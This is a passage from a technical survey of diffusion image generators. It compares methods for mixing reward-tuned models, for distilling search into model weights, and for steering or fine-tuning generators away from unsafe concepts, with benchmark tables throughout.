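| Diffusion Blend, one LoRA per step | 0.07, 0.36 | 0.31, 0.14 | 0.37, −0.04 | 5.6 |
| rewarded soup | −0.20, 0.23 | −0.12, −0.04 | 0.21, −0.14 | 5.5 |
| CoDe | 0.16, 0.00 | 0.30, −0.04 | 0.41, −0.10 | 185 |
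| gradient guidance | −0.25, 0.32 | −0.08, 0.14 | 0.21, −0.04 | 122 |

When the rewards are weighted equally, Diffusion Blend improves the combined reward as much as a separate training run does. Using one LoRA per step works nearly as well and takes only slightly longer than ordinary sampling.

The results here contradict the soup's first hypothesis, that a model with averaged weights scores at least the average of the original models' scores. The model tuned on ImageReward scores 0.41 on ImageReward and −0.17 on VILA, and the one tuned on VILA scores −0.19 and 0.47, so an equal soup should reach at least 0.11 and 0.15. It gets −0.12 and −0.04, while Diffusion Blend exceeds both averages. The two sets of weights may have moved too far apart during training. Averaging the LoRA matrices separately would also weaken a soup, but Cheng and colleagues say only that they averaged the parameters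 of the denoising network.

The soup also falls behind as the number of rewards grows. With equal weights, the average gain over the base model was:

| Rewards | Diffusion Blend | One LoRA per step | Rewarded soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

A harder test combined VILA with a reward for images that compress to small JPEG files. Smooth images with little detail compress well but tend to score low on VILA. A model tuned only for compressibility scored 1.52 on compressibility and −0.40 on VILA. At equal weights, Diffusion Blend scored 1.00 on compressibility and 0.18 on VILA, against 0.30 and 0.02 for the soup and 0.22 and 0.03 for CoDe. Gradient guidance could not be tested because the compressibility reward has no gradient.

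Kim and colleagues found that steering handled combined rewards better than fine-tuning, while Cheng and colleagues found the reverse. The results differ partly because the two studies tested different kinds of steering. The gradient guidance in the table uses DAS's guided step and gradually rising strength, but it omits the particles and normalizes the gradients. The fine-tuning methods also differed, since DPOK has a KL penalty, whereas DDPO and plain AlignProp do not. Neither study compared DAS with Diffusion Blend.

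The evidence for Diffusion Blend is also narrow. Cheng and colleagues tested it only on the rewards used in training and reported no human ratings. They also didn't compare it with best-of-2, which would need about as many model evaluations as mixing two models. The pattern did hold when they trained on all of GenEval's prompts. Diffusion Blend beat the soup again on SDXL, but there they trained and tested on a single prompt, "an orange colored sandwich".

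### Exact mixtures with particles

Particles can correct the error that mixing leaves. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, run many particles with the mixed score (1 − w)·s₁ + w·s₂ and change the logarithm of each particle's weight at the rate

−(σₜ²/2)·w·(1 − w)·‖s₁(xₜ) − s₂(xₜ)‖².

The sampler then copies or drops particles according to these weights. When w is between 0 and 1, particles lose weight where the two models' scores differ, which offsets the excess weight that mixing alone gives those regions. In classifier-free guidance, w is above 1, so particles gain weight there instead. The correction needs no extra model evaluations per particle because the sampler has already computed both scores.

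With perfect networks and infinitely many particles, the result is the exact geometric mean of the two models. If both models sampled exactly from their own tilted distributions at the same β, that mean would be the distribution tilted by the weighted reward. This would remove Diffusion Blend's approximation, but it would require running every tuned model for every particle.

Skreta and colleagues tested the correction on images using classifier-free guidance on SDXL instead of reward-tuned models. They used eight prompts, each for two objects in different colours. The GenEval score rose from 0.16 to 0.27 and ImageReward from 0.87 to 0.94. But each corrected image came from a batch of 64 particles and was compared with ordinary single images, not with best-of-64. The images within a batch were also nearly identical. Shrinking the weights and resampling during only part of the process restored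 some variety and raised ImageReward to 1.13, but removed the guarantee of an exact result.

*Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) extends the correction to almost any formula built from several models' probabilities, with an optional extra reward. For example, multiplying two reward-tuned models' distributions and dividing by the base model's, which would otherwise be counted twice, gives the tilt for r₁ + r₂.

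This generality takes more computation, because the sampler must track each particle's probability under every model. In the test on handwritten digits, the sampler used ten random probes per model at each step to estimate how the model's velocity field spreads or concentrates probability. One model drew 1s and 6s, and the other 1s and 7s. A formula that favoured images likely under the first model and unlikely under the second gave the highest weights to 6s, as intended. When the formula favoured 1s but a reward favoured images that look like an upside-down 9, the top image changed from a 1 to a 6 as the reward's strength increased.

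In the test that favoured 6s, the logarithms of the weights differed by thousands, so almost all of the weight fell on one model's particles. These images have only 784 pixels. The weights would probably be even more uneven with Stable Diffusion v1.5, which works with 16,384 values, but the method has not yet been tested on a generator of that size.

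## Can search be trained into the weights?

A model can be trained to produce some of what search finds, with little or no more computation than ordinary sampling. In the clearest image experiment, a small network that corrects the starting noise kept nearly half of the gain from noise optimization and took about 1% of the time. Unlike search, however, it can't check an image and try again.

A network can learn to imitate the result of classifier-free guidance closely because guidance applies a fixed formula at every step. Search is harder to imitate because what it tries or keeps depends on the scores of earlier attempts, and a network that produces its answer in one pass has no such scores.

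### Guidance in one pass

Classifier-free guidance takes two model evaluations per step. Meng, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *On Distillation of Guided Diffusion Models*, proposed training a single student network to reproduce the combined result. The basic loss is

‖ ε_student(xₜ, prompt, ω) − [ ω·ε(xₜ, prompt) + (1 − ω)·ε(xₜ, no prompt) ] ‖²

In guidance distillation, the student model receives the guidance strength ω as an input, so users can still choose it for each image. Generating an image in 40 steps takes 40 evaluations instead of 80. McAllister and colleagues also halved the number of evaluations by tuning a model on a reward and then dropping guidance, but guidance distillation needs no reward.

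Jensen and Sadat (2025), in *Efficient Distillation of Classifier-Free Guidance using Adapters*, point out two problems with the original method. It retrains the whole network, which requires expensive hardware and overwrites the base model. It also trains on real images with added noise, which are rather different from the half-finished images produced during guided sampling. Their version first runs the guided sampler and stores every intermediate state with its guided estimate. It then trains small added layers, called adapters, to reproduce those estimates while the base model stays frozen.

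For SDXL, the training data came from one guided run for each of 500 captions, and the training fit on one consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The images' FID, a measure of how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, was about as good as with ordinary guidance.

Keeping the base model also helps people who have built on it. Hsiao (2024), in *Plug and Play Diffusion Distillation*, notes that models fine-tuned from the original base are not compatible with the distilled model after standard distillation. Adapters, by contrast, can work with other models from the same base. Developers can also try to erase a concept from a model by distilling guidance that points away from it.

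In *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model*, Galashov, Pokle and colleagues (2025) train only a small network that picks the guidance strength ω for each prompt and step. The generator stays frozen and still needs both evaluations. To train the network, they add noise to a real image, remove some of it with guidance, and compare the result with the same image at the lower noise level. They can add a reward for the clean-image estimate, such as a CLIP score, while keeping the first objective to guard against reward hacking. With the CLIP reward, the learned strengths made images follow their prompts better.

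### Learning a better starting noise

*ReNO* optimizes a one-step generator's starting noise separately for each image. *Noise Hypernetworks* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a network to improve the noise in a similar way in one pass. The two papers share several authors.

The idea rests on a second way to reach the reward-tilted distribution. Let π(z) be the probability density of ordinary noise and M(z) the image that the generator makes from noise z. The base probability p(x) of an image is the total probability of all the noises that lead to it. Now reweight the noise:

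π*(z) = π(z)·exp( r(M(z))/β ) / Z

All noises that lead to the same image x have the same reward, so the tilt multiplies their total probability, p(x), by exp(r(x)/β)/Z, which gives p*(x). A frozen generator that starts from tilted noise therefore samples exactly from the tilted distribution. Suppose 30% of noises lead to images with four wolves, which have a reward of 1, and the rest lead to images with a reward of 0. At β = 1, the tilt raises the share of images with four wolves to 54%.

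Reweighting the noise also avoids a problem that *Adjoint Matching* describes, where fine-tuning can't change how often each starting noise comes up.

Nobody can sample from π* directly, so the hypernetwork learns a correction f(z) and passes z + f(z) to the generator. It should raise the reward without moving the noise too far, which requires the KL divergence between corrected and ordinary noise. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of f. If the correction is smooth and never sends two noises to the same place, the usual rule for changing variables gives

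KL = E[ log π(z) − log π(z + f(z)) − log|det(I + J)| ]

For normally distributed noise, the first two terms add up to z·f(z) + ½‖f(z)‖². By a standard identity called Stein's lemma, the average of z·f(z) equals the average of tr J, the sum of J's diagonal entries. Therefore

KL = E[ ½‖f(z)‖² + tr J − log|det(I + J)| ]

If f shifts every noise by the same amount, J is zero and only the squared length remains. Eyring and colleagues drop the last two terms in general and maximize

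E[ r( M(z + f(z)) ) − (β/2)·‖f(z)‖² ],

with β = 1 in their experiments. They prove that the dropped terms add up to at most d·(−log(1 − L) − L), where d is the number of noise values. L limits how fast the correction can change as the noise changes, and it has to be below 1.

This condition is strict. With the 16,384 noise values of Stable Diffusion v1.5, the worst-case error is 88 at L = 0.1 and falls below 1 only around L = 0.01. Training does not enforce any limit on L. It starts from f = 0 and penalizes large corrections, which helps but does not guarantee that the approximation holds.

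The KL divergence between the new images and the base model's images is also at most the KL divergence between the new noise and ordinary noise, because passing two distributions through the same function can never increase the KL divergence between them (the data processing inequality). Direct fine-tuning of a one-step generator has no comparably simple penalty, because the KL divergence between its old and new images is usually too hard to compute.

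### How much of the gain remains?

The hypernetwork is a copy of the generator with a LoRA, and it outputs only the correction. It adds one model evaluation per image. Eyring and colleagues trained it on about 70,000 prompts with ReNO's mixture of rewards, then tested it on GenEval, whose prompts were not in the training data.

In the next table, best-of-n draws 50 images and ReNO runs for 50 rounds. Prompt optimization uses a language model to generate 50 rewordings of the prompt. SD-Turbo and SANA-Sprint take one step here, and FLUX.1-schnell takes four.

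| Generator and method | GenEval | Counting | Position | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.2 |
| with hypernetwork | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.3 |
| with prompt optimization | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 95 |
| with best-of-50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 10 |
| with ReNO | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 20 |
| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| with hypernetwork | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.3 |
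| with prompt optimization | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 95 |
| with best-of-50 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 15 |
| with ReNO | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 30 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.7 |
| with hypernetwork | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| with ReNO | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 40 |

The hypernetwork achieves 45% to 57% of ReNO's gain, depending on the generator. (For FLUX.1-schnell, the paper's text gives 0.71 instead of 0.72.) One extra evaluation also helps more when used for the hypernetwork than for a second sampling step, which raises SANA-Sprint's score only to 0.72.

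Best-of-50 is a slow baseline, though. Each candidate takes about 0.3 seconds on SANA-Sprint, so best-of-2 would take about 0.6 seconds and best-of-4 about 1.2. Either might match the hypernetwork, but Eyring and colleagues tested only n = 50.

Training ran on six H100s for about 25 epochs. If each epoch covers every prompt once, training generates 1.75 million images, and each one needs gradients through both the hypernetwork and the generator. By this estimate, training uses about as much compute as ReNO needs for 70,000 images. A service that makes more images than that would save compute by using the hypernetwork instead of ReNO, if it can accept the lower score.

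Direct LoRA tuning of SANA-Sprint on the same rewards made the model worse:

| Sampling steps | SANA-Sprint | LoRA tuning | Hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The tuned model's images had strong artifacts that raised the reward. This comparison shows what can happen without a penalty, but not how well fine-tuning works in general. Both methods used the same learning rate, which may have been too high for direct tuning. In a simpler test that rewarded redness, Eyring and colleagues had to lower the rate for direct tuning because the model otherwise collapsed to pure red images.

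The hypernetwork's advantage shrinks with more sampling steps. At 32 steps it raises SANA-Sprint's score only from 0.71 to 0.72, though this generator was designed for very few steps. The hypernetwork also needs enough capacity. A LoRA of rank 64 worked as well as rank 128, but at rank 8 the gain disappeared.

Variety fell slightly. Across 50 images for each GenEval prompt, the average perceptual distance fell from 0.608 to 0.592. The average similarity between DINO embeddings rose from 0.780 to 0.825, so dissimilarity (one minus similarity) fell by about a fifth.

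### Training on what search finds

A hypernetwork learns from the reward's gradient, not from the results of a search. Another approach is to run a search during training and teach the generator to take the same steps in ordinary sampling.

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design*, call their version VIDD. It takes a half-finished sample xₜ, lets a recent copy of the model make the next step, and compares the estimated reward before and after. The student q then trains to maximize

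average of exp( (r̂(xₜ₋₁) − r̂(xₜ))/β )·log q(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ)

At β = 1, a step that raises the estimated reward by 0.5 gets a weight of 1.65, and one that lowers it by 0.5 gets 0.61. FK steering uses the same factor as its difference potential, but VIDD uses it to weight the steps the model learns from.

The half-finished samples come partly from the original model, for variety, and partly from the recent copy. VIDD updates this copy only occasionally, because a target that changes at every training step can make training unstable. In the DNA experiment, updating the copy at every step gave a predicted activity of 7.06, compared with 8.28 when it was updated every fifth step.

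VIDD's objective approximates the forward KL divergence, which penalizes missing modes, but this doesn't guarantee variety. In one protein task, VIDD reduced a diversity score from 0.91 to 0.52, the same final score as DDPO.

The evidence for VIDD comes entirely from biomolecular design. It beat DDPO on the target measures for proteins, DNA and small molecules, where rewards often come from programs that don't provide gradients. These models and rewards differ a lot from those used in image generation, so the results support the training method but don't predict how much it would improve image generators.

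Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, tested a similar idea on images. Their method, DAV, alternates between two stages:

1. Search with the current model. At each denoising step, draw four candidates for the next state and pick one at random, with higher probability for those with a higher estimated reward. If the reward has a gradient, it also shifts the candidates toward higher reward.
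2. Train on the result. Adjust the weights so that ordinary sampling becomes more likely to take the steps that the search took.

The next search starts from the updated model. As in DAS, the reward has little influence early in sampling. With DAV's image settings, it has less than 1% of its full strength at the first of 50 steps and about 8% halfway through.

Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on the aesthetic score with 40 simple animal prompts. DAV-KL adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. For DDPO and DRaFT without a penalty, the table uses the last checkpoint before their images collapsed, which is fairer than a fixed stopping point. ImageReward was not used in training, and variety is measured as the average perceptual distance between images across all prompts.

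| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Variety | Training, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 | – |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 72 |
| DDPO with KL penalty | 6.93 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 83 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 1.7 |
| DRaFT with KL penalty | 6.78 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 220 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 82 |
| DAV-KL | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 | 99 |
| DAS, without training | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 | – |

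DAV has the highest aesthetic score and keeps ImageReward near the base model's. DAV-KL loses much of that aesthetic gain but has a better ImageReward and more variety. With ordinary sampling, DAV-KL nearly matches DAS on both rewards, so training has put most of the benefit of steering into the weights, though with some loss of variety.

The aesthetic scores were similar across three training runs, but DDPO's ImageReward score varied so much (standard deviation 1.01) that DDPO's exact position in the table means little. DRaFT remains the obvious choice for someone with two GPU-hours, though its images match human preferences less well.

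Repeating the search with the updated model was essential. The aesthetic score did not rise when every search used the original model, or when training only gave more weight to ordinary samples with high rewards. But repetition also changes the target. With perfect search, perfect training and a constant reward strength, two rounds would tilt the original model toward the reward twice, and ten rounds ten times. Repeated best-of-n distillation of language models has the same risk. In DAV's tests, too many training steps per search reduced both prompt fit and variety.

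DAV also works without reward gradients. On a reward for small JPEG files, six epochs of DAV-KL beat 100 epochs of DDPO while using half the GPU-hours.

### What a trained model can't do

ReNO can keep adjusting the noise if a picture still has the wrong number of wolves, whereas a hypernetwork makes one correction without checking the resulting picture. Search can also make 50 attempts at a hard prompt and one at an easy prompt, while a distilled model uses the same amount of computation on both. These differences probably explain part of the gap between the hypernetwork and ReNO, although a larger network or longer training might close some of it.

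The reward is also fixed after training. A ReNO user can drop PickScore from the mixture for the next image, but a hypernetwork user would have to train the network again. Guidance distillation keeps ω adjustable by making it an input to the network. None of these methods does the same for reward weights, though a network could in principle take them as inputs if it were trained on many combinations.

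Performance on unfamiliar prompts is harder to judge. The hypernetwork improved results on unseen GenEval prompts, but its training data included other prompts about objects and their attributes. On DPG-Bench, which uses long descriptions, it raised SANA-Sprint's score from 77.6 to 79.2, but a second sampling step alone raised it to 79.1. The reward models cut off captions after 77 tokens, so ReNO would also have trouble with the end of a long prompt. DAV's 40 animal prompts provide even less evidence, since Lee and colleagues describe no separate test prompts for images.

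Search can work without training prompts similar to the new one if the reward works for the new prompt and the generator sometimes produces the right image.

### Does search still help after distillation?

Search often helps even after distillation, because the distilled model's samples still vary in quality. Su and colleagues applied best-of-n to both the original models and the VIDD-trained ones, using 128 samples for the two protein-binding tasks and 32 for the others.

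| Task | Original | Original, best-of-n | VIDD | VIDD, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| protein structure, share of β-sheet | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| DNA, predicted activity | 0.14 | 1.30 | 8.28 | 8.40 |
| small molecule, docking score | 7.2 | 10.2 | 9.4 | 12.1 |
| protein binding to PD-L1 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| protein binding to IFNAR2 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

For small molecules, best-of-32 on the original model beats one sample from the distilled model. Best-of-32 adds 2.7 points to the distilled model, almost as much as the 3.0 points it adds to the original. On three of the other tasks, distillation already raises the score so much that search adds little. Search also reduces variety in both binding tasks, from 0.55 to 0.39 for PD-L1 and from 0.52 to 0.43 for IFNAR2.

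The image results from DAV are less clear. Running its search on the trained model raised the aesthetic score, the reward being optimized, from 8.04 to 9.18, and from 6.99 to 8.66 for DAV-KL. Variety stayed the same, but ImageReward, the held-out reward, showed no clear improvement, going from 0.95 to 0.91 for DAV and from 1.13 to 1.14 for DAV-KL. In DAV's DNA experiment, where a separately trained model graded the results, the same kind of search raised predicted activity from 7.71 to 9.24.

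For images, the better evidence is still Bhatnagar's test of best-of-16 on a Flow-GRPO model, where search added about ten points. Nobody has yet reported the same test for a noise hypernetwork. It would be easy to run, since one can correct several random noises, generate an image from each, and keep the image with the highest reward. With four candidates on SANA-Sprint, this would take less than two seconds, compared with 30 for ReNO.

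## Can safety steering be removed from an open-weight generator?

Anyone who runs an open-weight generator on their own computer can remove safety steering, because safety guidance and output filters are part of the sampling program, which that person controls. Fine-tuning persists better than steering because it changes the downloaded weights themselves, so its effects remain whatever program runs the model. But it is also harder to correct if it spoils harmless pictures.

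### Who controls the sampling program?

The first version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that blacked out explicit images. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) points out that users could easily disable the filter because the code and weights were public.

On a hosted service, the customer only sends a prompt and receives an image, which is all the access that best-of-n requires. The operator controls both the weights and the sampling program, so the customer can't remove either kind of safeguard, and the difference between them largely disappears. The same generator can also be available for download. When Black Forest Labs (2025) released FLUX.2 [dev], people could download its weights or use it through several hosting companies. If one of those companies added safety guidance, it would apply to all of that company's customers but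 not to anyone running the downloaded weights.

### Steering away from unsafe concepts

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, extended classifier-free guidance to safety. Their method, SLD, makes an extra noise prediction for a written list of unsafe concepts, such as violence, nudity and drug use. Each step then moves toward the prompt and away from the list:

ε̂ = ε(xₜ, no prompt) + ω·[ ε(xₜ, prompt) − ε(xₜ, no prompt) − γ ]

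γ = μ·[ ε(xₜ, unsafe) − ε(xₜ, no prompt) ]

With γ = 0, this is ordinary guidance. The sampler sets μ separately for each value in the noisy image, and μ is zero wherever the prompt's prediction exceeds the unsafe one by at least a chosen threshold. This limits how much harmless pictures change. The full method also builds up momentum when the correction keeps pointing in the same direction. The extra prediction raises the number of model evaluations for a 40-step image from 80 to 120.

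Schramowski and colleagues tested SLD on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with I2P, a set of 4,703 real user prompts that often lead to inappropriate images. They ran two automatic classifiers on ten images per prompt. The FID column, where lower is better, uses images generated from ordinary captions.

| Setting | Steps before the guidance starts | Inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| no safety guidance | – | 39% | 14.4 |
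| weak | 15 | 29% | 15.8 |
| medium | 10 | 19% | 16.9 |
| strong | 7 | 13% | 18.3 |
| maximum | 0 | 9% | 18.8 |

The classifiers' false alarm rate was also around 9%, so the maximum setting may have left few truly inappropriate images. FID got worse as guidance got stronger. In a user study, people rated about 63% of the SLD images at least as good as the originals, but that figure includes ties, so it does not show a preference for SLD.

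An automatic text check found only 1.5% of the I2P prompts toxic, yet 39% of the images generated from them without steering were inappropriate. Many people could therefore get such images without asking for them. Safety steering protects these users if they leave it on, even if it is easy to remove.

### Training the guidance into the weights

Gandikota and colleagues wanted a safeguard that would stay with the weights. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), resembles guidance distillation, except that the guidance points away from the concept. For a concept c, it trains the new model to make this prediction:

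ε_new(xₜ, c) = ε_base(xₜ, no prompt) − η·[ ε_base(xₜ, c) − ε_base(xₜ, no prompt) ]

The right-hand side is classifier-free guidance with ω = −η. At each noise level, it corresponds to dividing the base model's probability by P(c | x)^η, where P(c | x) is the probability that image x shows the concept. The result is a reward-tilted distribution with reward −log P(c | x) and β = 1/η. At η = 1, an image that shows the concept with probability 0.9 becomes 90 times less likely relative to one that shows it with probability 0.01.

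ESD needs the name of the concept but no training images. The model being trained generates half-finished images of the concept, and a frozen copy of the base model supplies the two predictions on the right-hand side. Training takes 1,000 updates with one image each.

Gandikota and colleagues choose which layers to train based on what they want to remove. To remove an artist's style, they train only the layers that take the prompt as input, so the change mostly affects prompts that include the artist's name. To remove nudity, they train the other layers, because a picture can contain nudity even when the prompt has no mention of it.

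On the I2P prompts, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and in 134 after ESD. A larger η removed more but also damaged pictures of ten ordinary kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls:

| η | Nudity removed | Drop in recognizable objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Removing concepts by editing a model's weights has proved reversible, and Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) conclude in *EMMA* that current methods remove concepts only superficially. Gandikota and colleagues were too optimistic when they wrote in 2023 that users could not get around such edits even with access to the weights.

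### Damage to harmless pictures

In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared SLD with six methods that change the model, all on Stable Diffusion v1.5. The table gives averages for three targets: nudity, violence and disturbing content. For the "related words" column, they took the 100 dictionary words closest to each target and checked how often the model could still draw them. The ImageReward scores are for images generated from ordinary captions. UCE edits the weights with a formula in under a minute, and Receler trains a small added module.

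| Method | Target still appears | Related words drawn | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 65% | 61% | 0.17 |
| SLD | 34% | 54% | 0.11 |
| ESD | 34% | 12% | −0.28 |
| UCE | 60% | 57% | 0.19 |
| Receler | 27% | 33% | −0.07 |

SLD and ESD removed the same amount, but ESD did far more damage to related words. The supplement to the conference version, *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2025), repeats the test with five different seeds and gets nearly the same numbers. Some of the words closest to "nudity" may not be harmless, which would make ESD's result look worse than it is. But removing the cartoon character Pikachu had a similar effect on bananas, which are also yellow. The base model drew a recognizable banana in 80% of images, compared with 50% under SLD and 20% after ESD.

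ESD's effectiveness depends heavily on how people use it. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave ESD a list of 14 keywords covering nudity, violence and horror, and it removed only 5% of unsafe images, while strong SLD removed 80%. They suggest that ESD's settings need tuning for each concept, which would explain why it did much better on nudity alone. AdvUnlearn, which trains the text encoder to resist hostile prompts, removed 71%, but its ImageReward on harmless captions was −0.65, compared with −0.11 for strong SLD. ESD had the best FID of all the methods, no doubt partly because it had changed so little.

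Tests with random captions can also miss the damage. When *Erasing More Than Intended* (2025) used ESD to remove "cat", the share of recognizable panthers fell from 84% to 42%, while houses and hot-air balloons stayed at 100%. Receler removed cats more thoroughly, but only 15% of panthers and 27% of tigers were still recognizable. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six weight edits, but no steering methods, on everyday objects. Accuracy on the concepts that should have survived fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, and it fell most for the concepts closest to the target.

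Newer methods of both kinds do better. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) uses reward fine-tuning for removal, training FLUX.1 schnell with Flow-GRPO. One reward combines a nudity detector's score with how well the image matches a cleaned-up version of the prompt. A second reward, for unrelated prompts, penalizes images that drift from stored reference pictures. Training switches between the two rewards and spends more time on unrelated prompts once removal is going well.

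On prompts meant to provoke nudity, the model still produced it 9% of the time after FlowErase-RL, 70% after ESD and 33% with DVE, a steering method for flow models. In a separate test that removed objects, the model still drew 98% of the other objects after FlowErase-RL, 55% after ESD and only 19% with DVE. Steering can therefore do more damage than fine-tuning, the reverse of Moon and colleagues' result for SLD and ESD. FlowErase-RL also improved the CLIP score for how well images fit ordinary captions, but CLIP was part of its training reward.

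*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), or DSC, is an addition to existing steering methods. SLD uses one unsafe concept to determine what to avoid, how to correct it and when to stop. DSC instead checks at each step whether the correction would also remove something harmless that the prompt requires, then applies a direct correction, a more cautious one or none. The next table shows results for Stable Diffusion v1.4, with unsafe images counted on one set of prompts meant to provoke nudity. SAFREE is a steering method that removes unsafe parts from the prompt's numerical representation.

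| Method | Unsafe images | FID, harmless captions | CLIP score, harmless captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 80% | 25.0 | 31.4 |
| ESD | 46% | 27.4 | 30.6 |
| SLD | 48% | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| SLD with DSC | 9% | 32.7 | 28.7 |
| SAFREE | 28% | 25.3 | 31.0 |
| SAFREE with DSC | 2.5% | 21.0 | 30.4 |

DSC greatly reduced unsafe images and improved FID, though the images fitted harmless captions slightly less well.

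Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion v1, which dates from 2022. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit built to compare 12 removal methods under the same conditions, still uses v1.4 as its base. Little is known about how well most of these methods work on current generators.

### What one developer says it does

According to the model card for the open-weight *FLUX.2 dev*, Black Forest Labs filtered several categories of explicit material out of the pretraining data and worked with the non-profit Internet Watch Foundation to remove known child sexual abuse material. The company then fine-tuned the model in several targeted rounds. Black Forest Labs (2026) also says that it evaluates risks before each release, focusing on synthetic child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, and that no single measure can prevent all misuse.

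Other safeguards depend on the user. To download Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, users must share their contact information, accept a non-commercial licence and acknowledge an acceptable use policy. The licence can't block an image, but it may give the company grounds for legal action. According to the model card for NVIDIA's *flux.2-klein-4b*, a smaller version, users should add their own content filters, abuse monitoring and access controls.

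Outsiders can't easily check the data filtering. The European Open Source AI Index found no published list of data sources for FLUX.2. An older example suggests that filtering reduces unsafe output but doesn't eliminate it. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 as a new model on filtered data, which Gandikota and colleagues say took 150,000 GPU-hours. It still produced 417 images with exposed body parts on the I2P prompts, about half as many as v1.4 and three times as many as ESD.

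Filtering could also weaken steering, because SLD relies on what the generator has learned about unsafe content. For this reason, Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all such content from the training data. However, when they applied SLD to Stable Diffusion 2.0, filtering and SLD together worked better than either alone.

### Adjustable or persistent?

An operator can suit different users of the same generator by choosing a steering setting for each account. Schramowski and colleagues compare a professional artist with a four-year-old child. Their weak setting may leave nudity in an oil painting, which the artist may want but a child's app should not show. The operator can also change the list of unsafe concepts, and the change takes effect with the next image.

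This flexibility matters because safeguards can also block harmless requests. *OVERT* (2025) tests how often image services refuse them, and points out that most safety methods assume one fixed policy although people's values differ. With steering, an operator who notices that a safeguard is blocking harmless requests can correct it the same day.

Correcting fine-tuned weights takes longer. In Moon and colleagues' tests, ESD needed 106 minutes on one graphics card for each concept, while SLD needed no training. The developer then has to test and publish a new file, and people who downloaded the old one may never replace it, so any damage to harmless pictures stays in their copies. Wei and colleagues found that removal methods can also strengthen a generator's bias toward drawing men and white people, and developers can easily miss this before release.

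Fine-tuning adds no time to the generation of each image. SLD's extra prediction adds about 0.33 seconds per image, based on the earlier H200 timings for Stable Diffusion v1.5, so ESD's training would take less time than SLD adds after roughly 20,000 images. The actual number is probably lower, because Moon and colleagues trained on a slower card, where SLD would also take longer.

For an open-weight release, whether a safety method stays in place matters more than its cost. Chen and colleagues say methods like SLD may be unsuitable for such releases because users can bypass them, and they recommend fine-tuning that anticipates hostile prompts. If the safety training is a LoRA, the developer has to merge it into the model's weights, because users could leave out a separate file. The developer also has to find any damage to harmless pictures before release.
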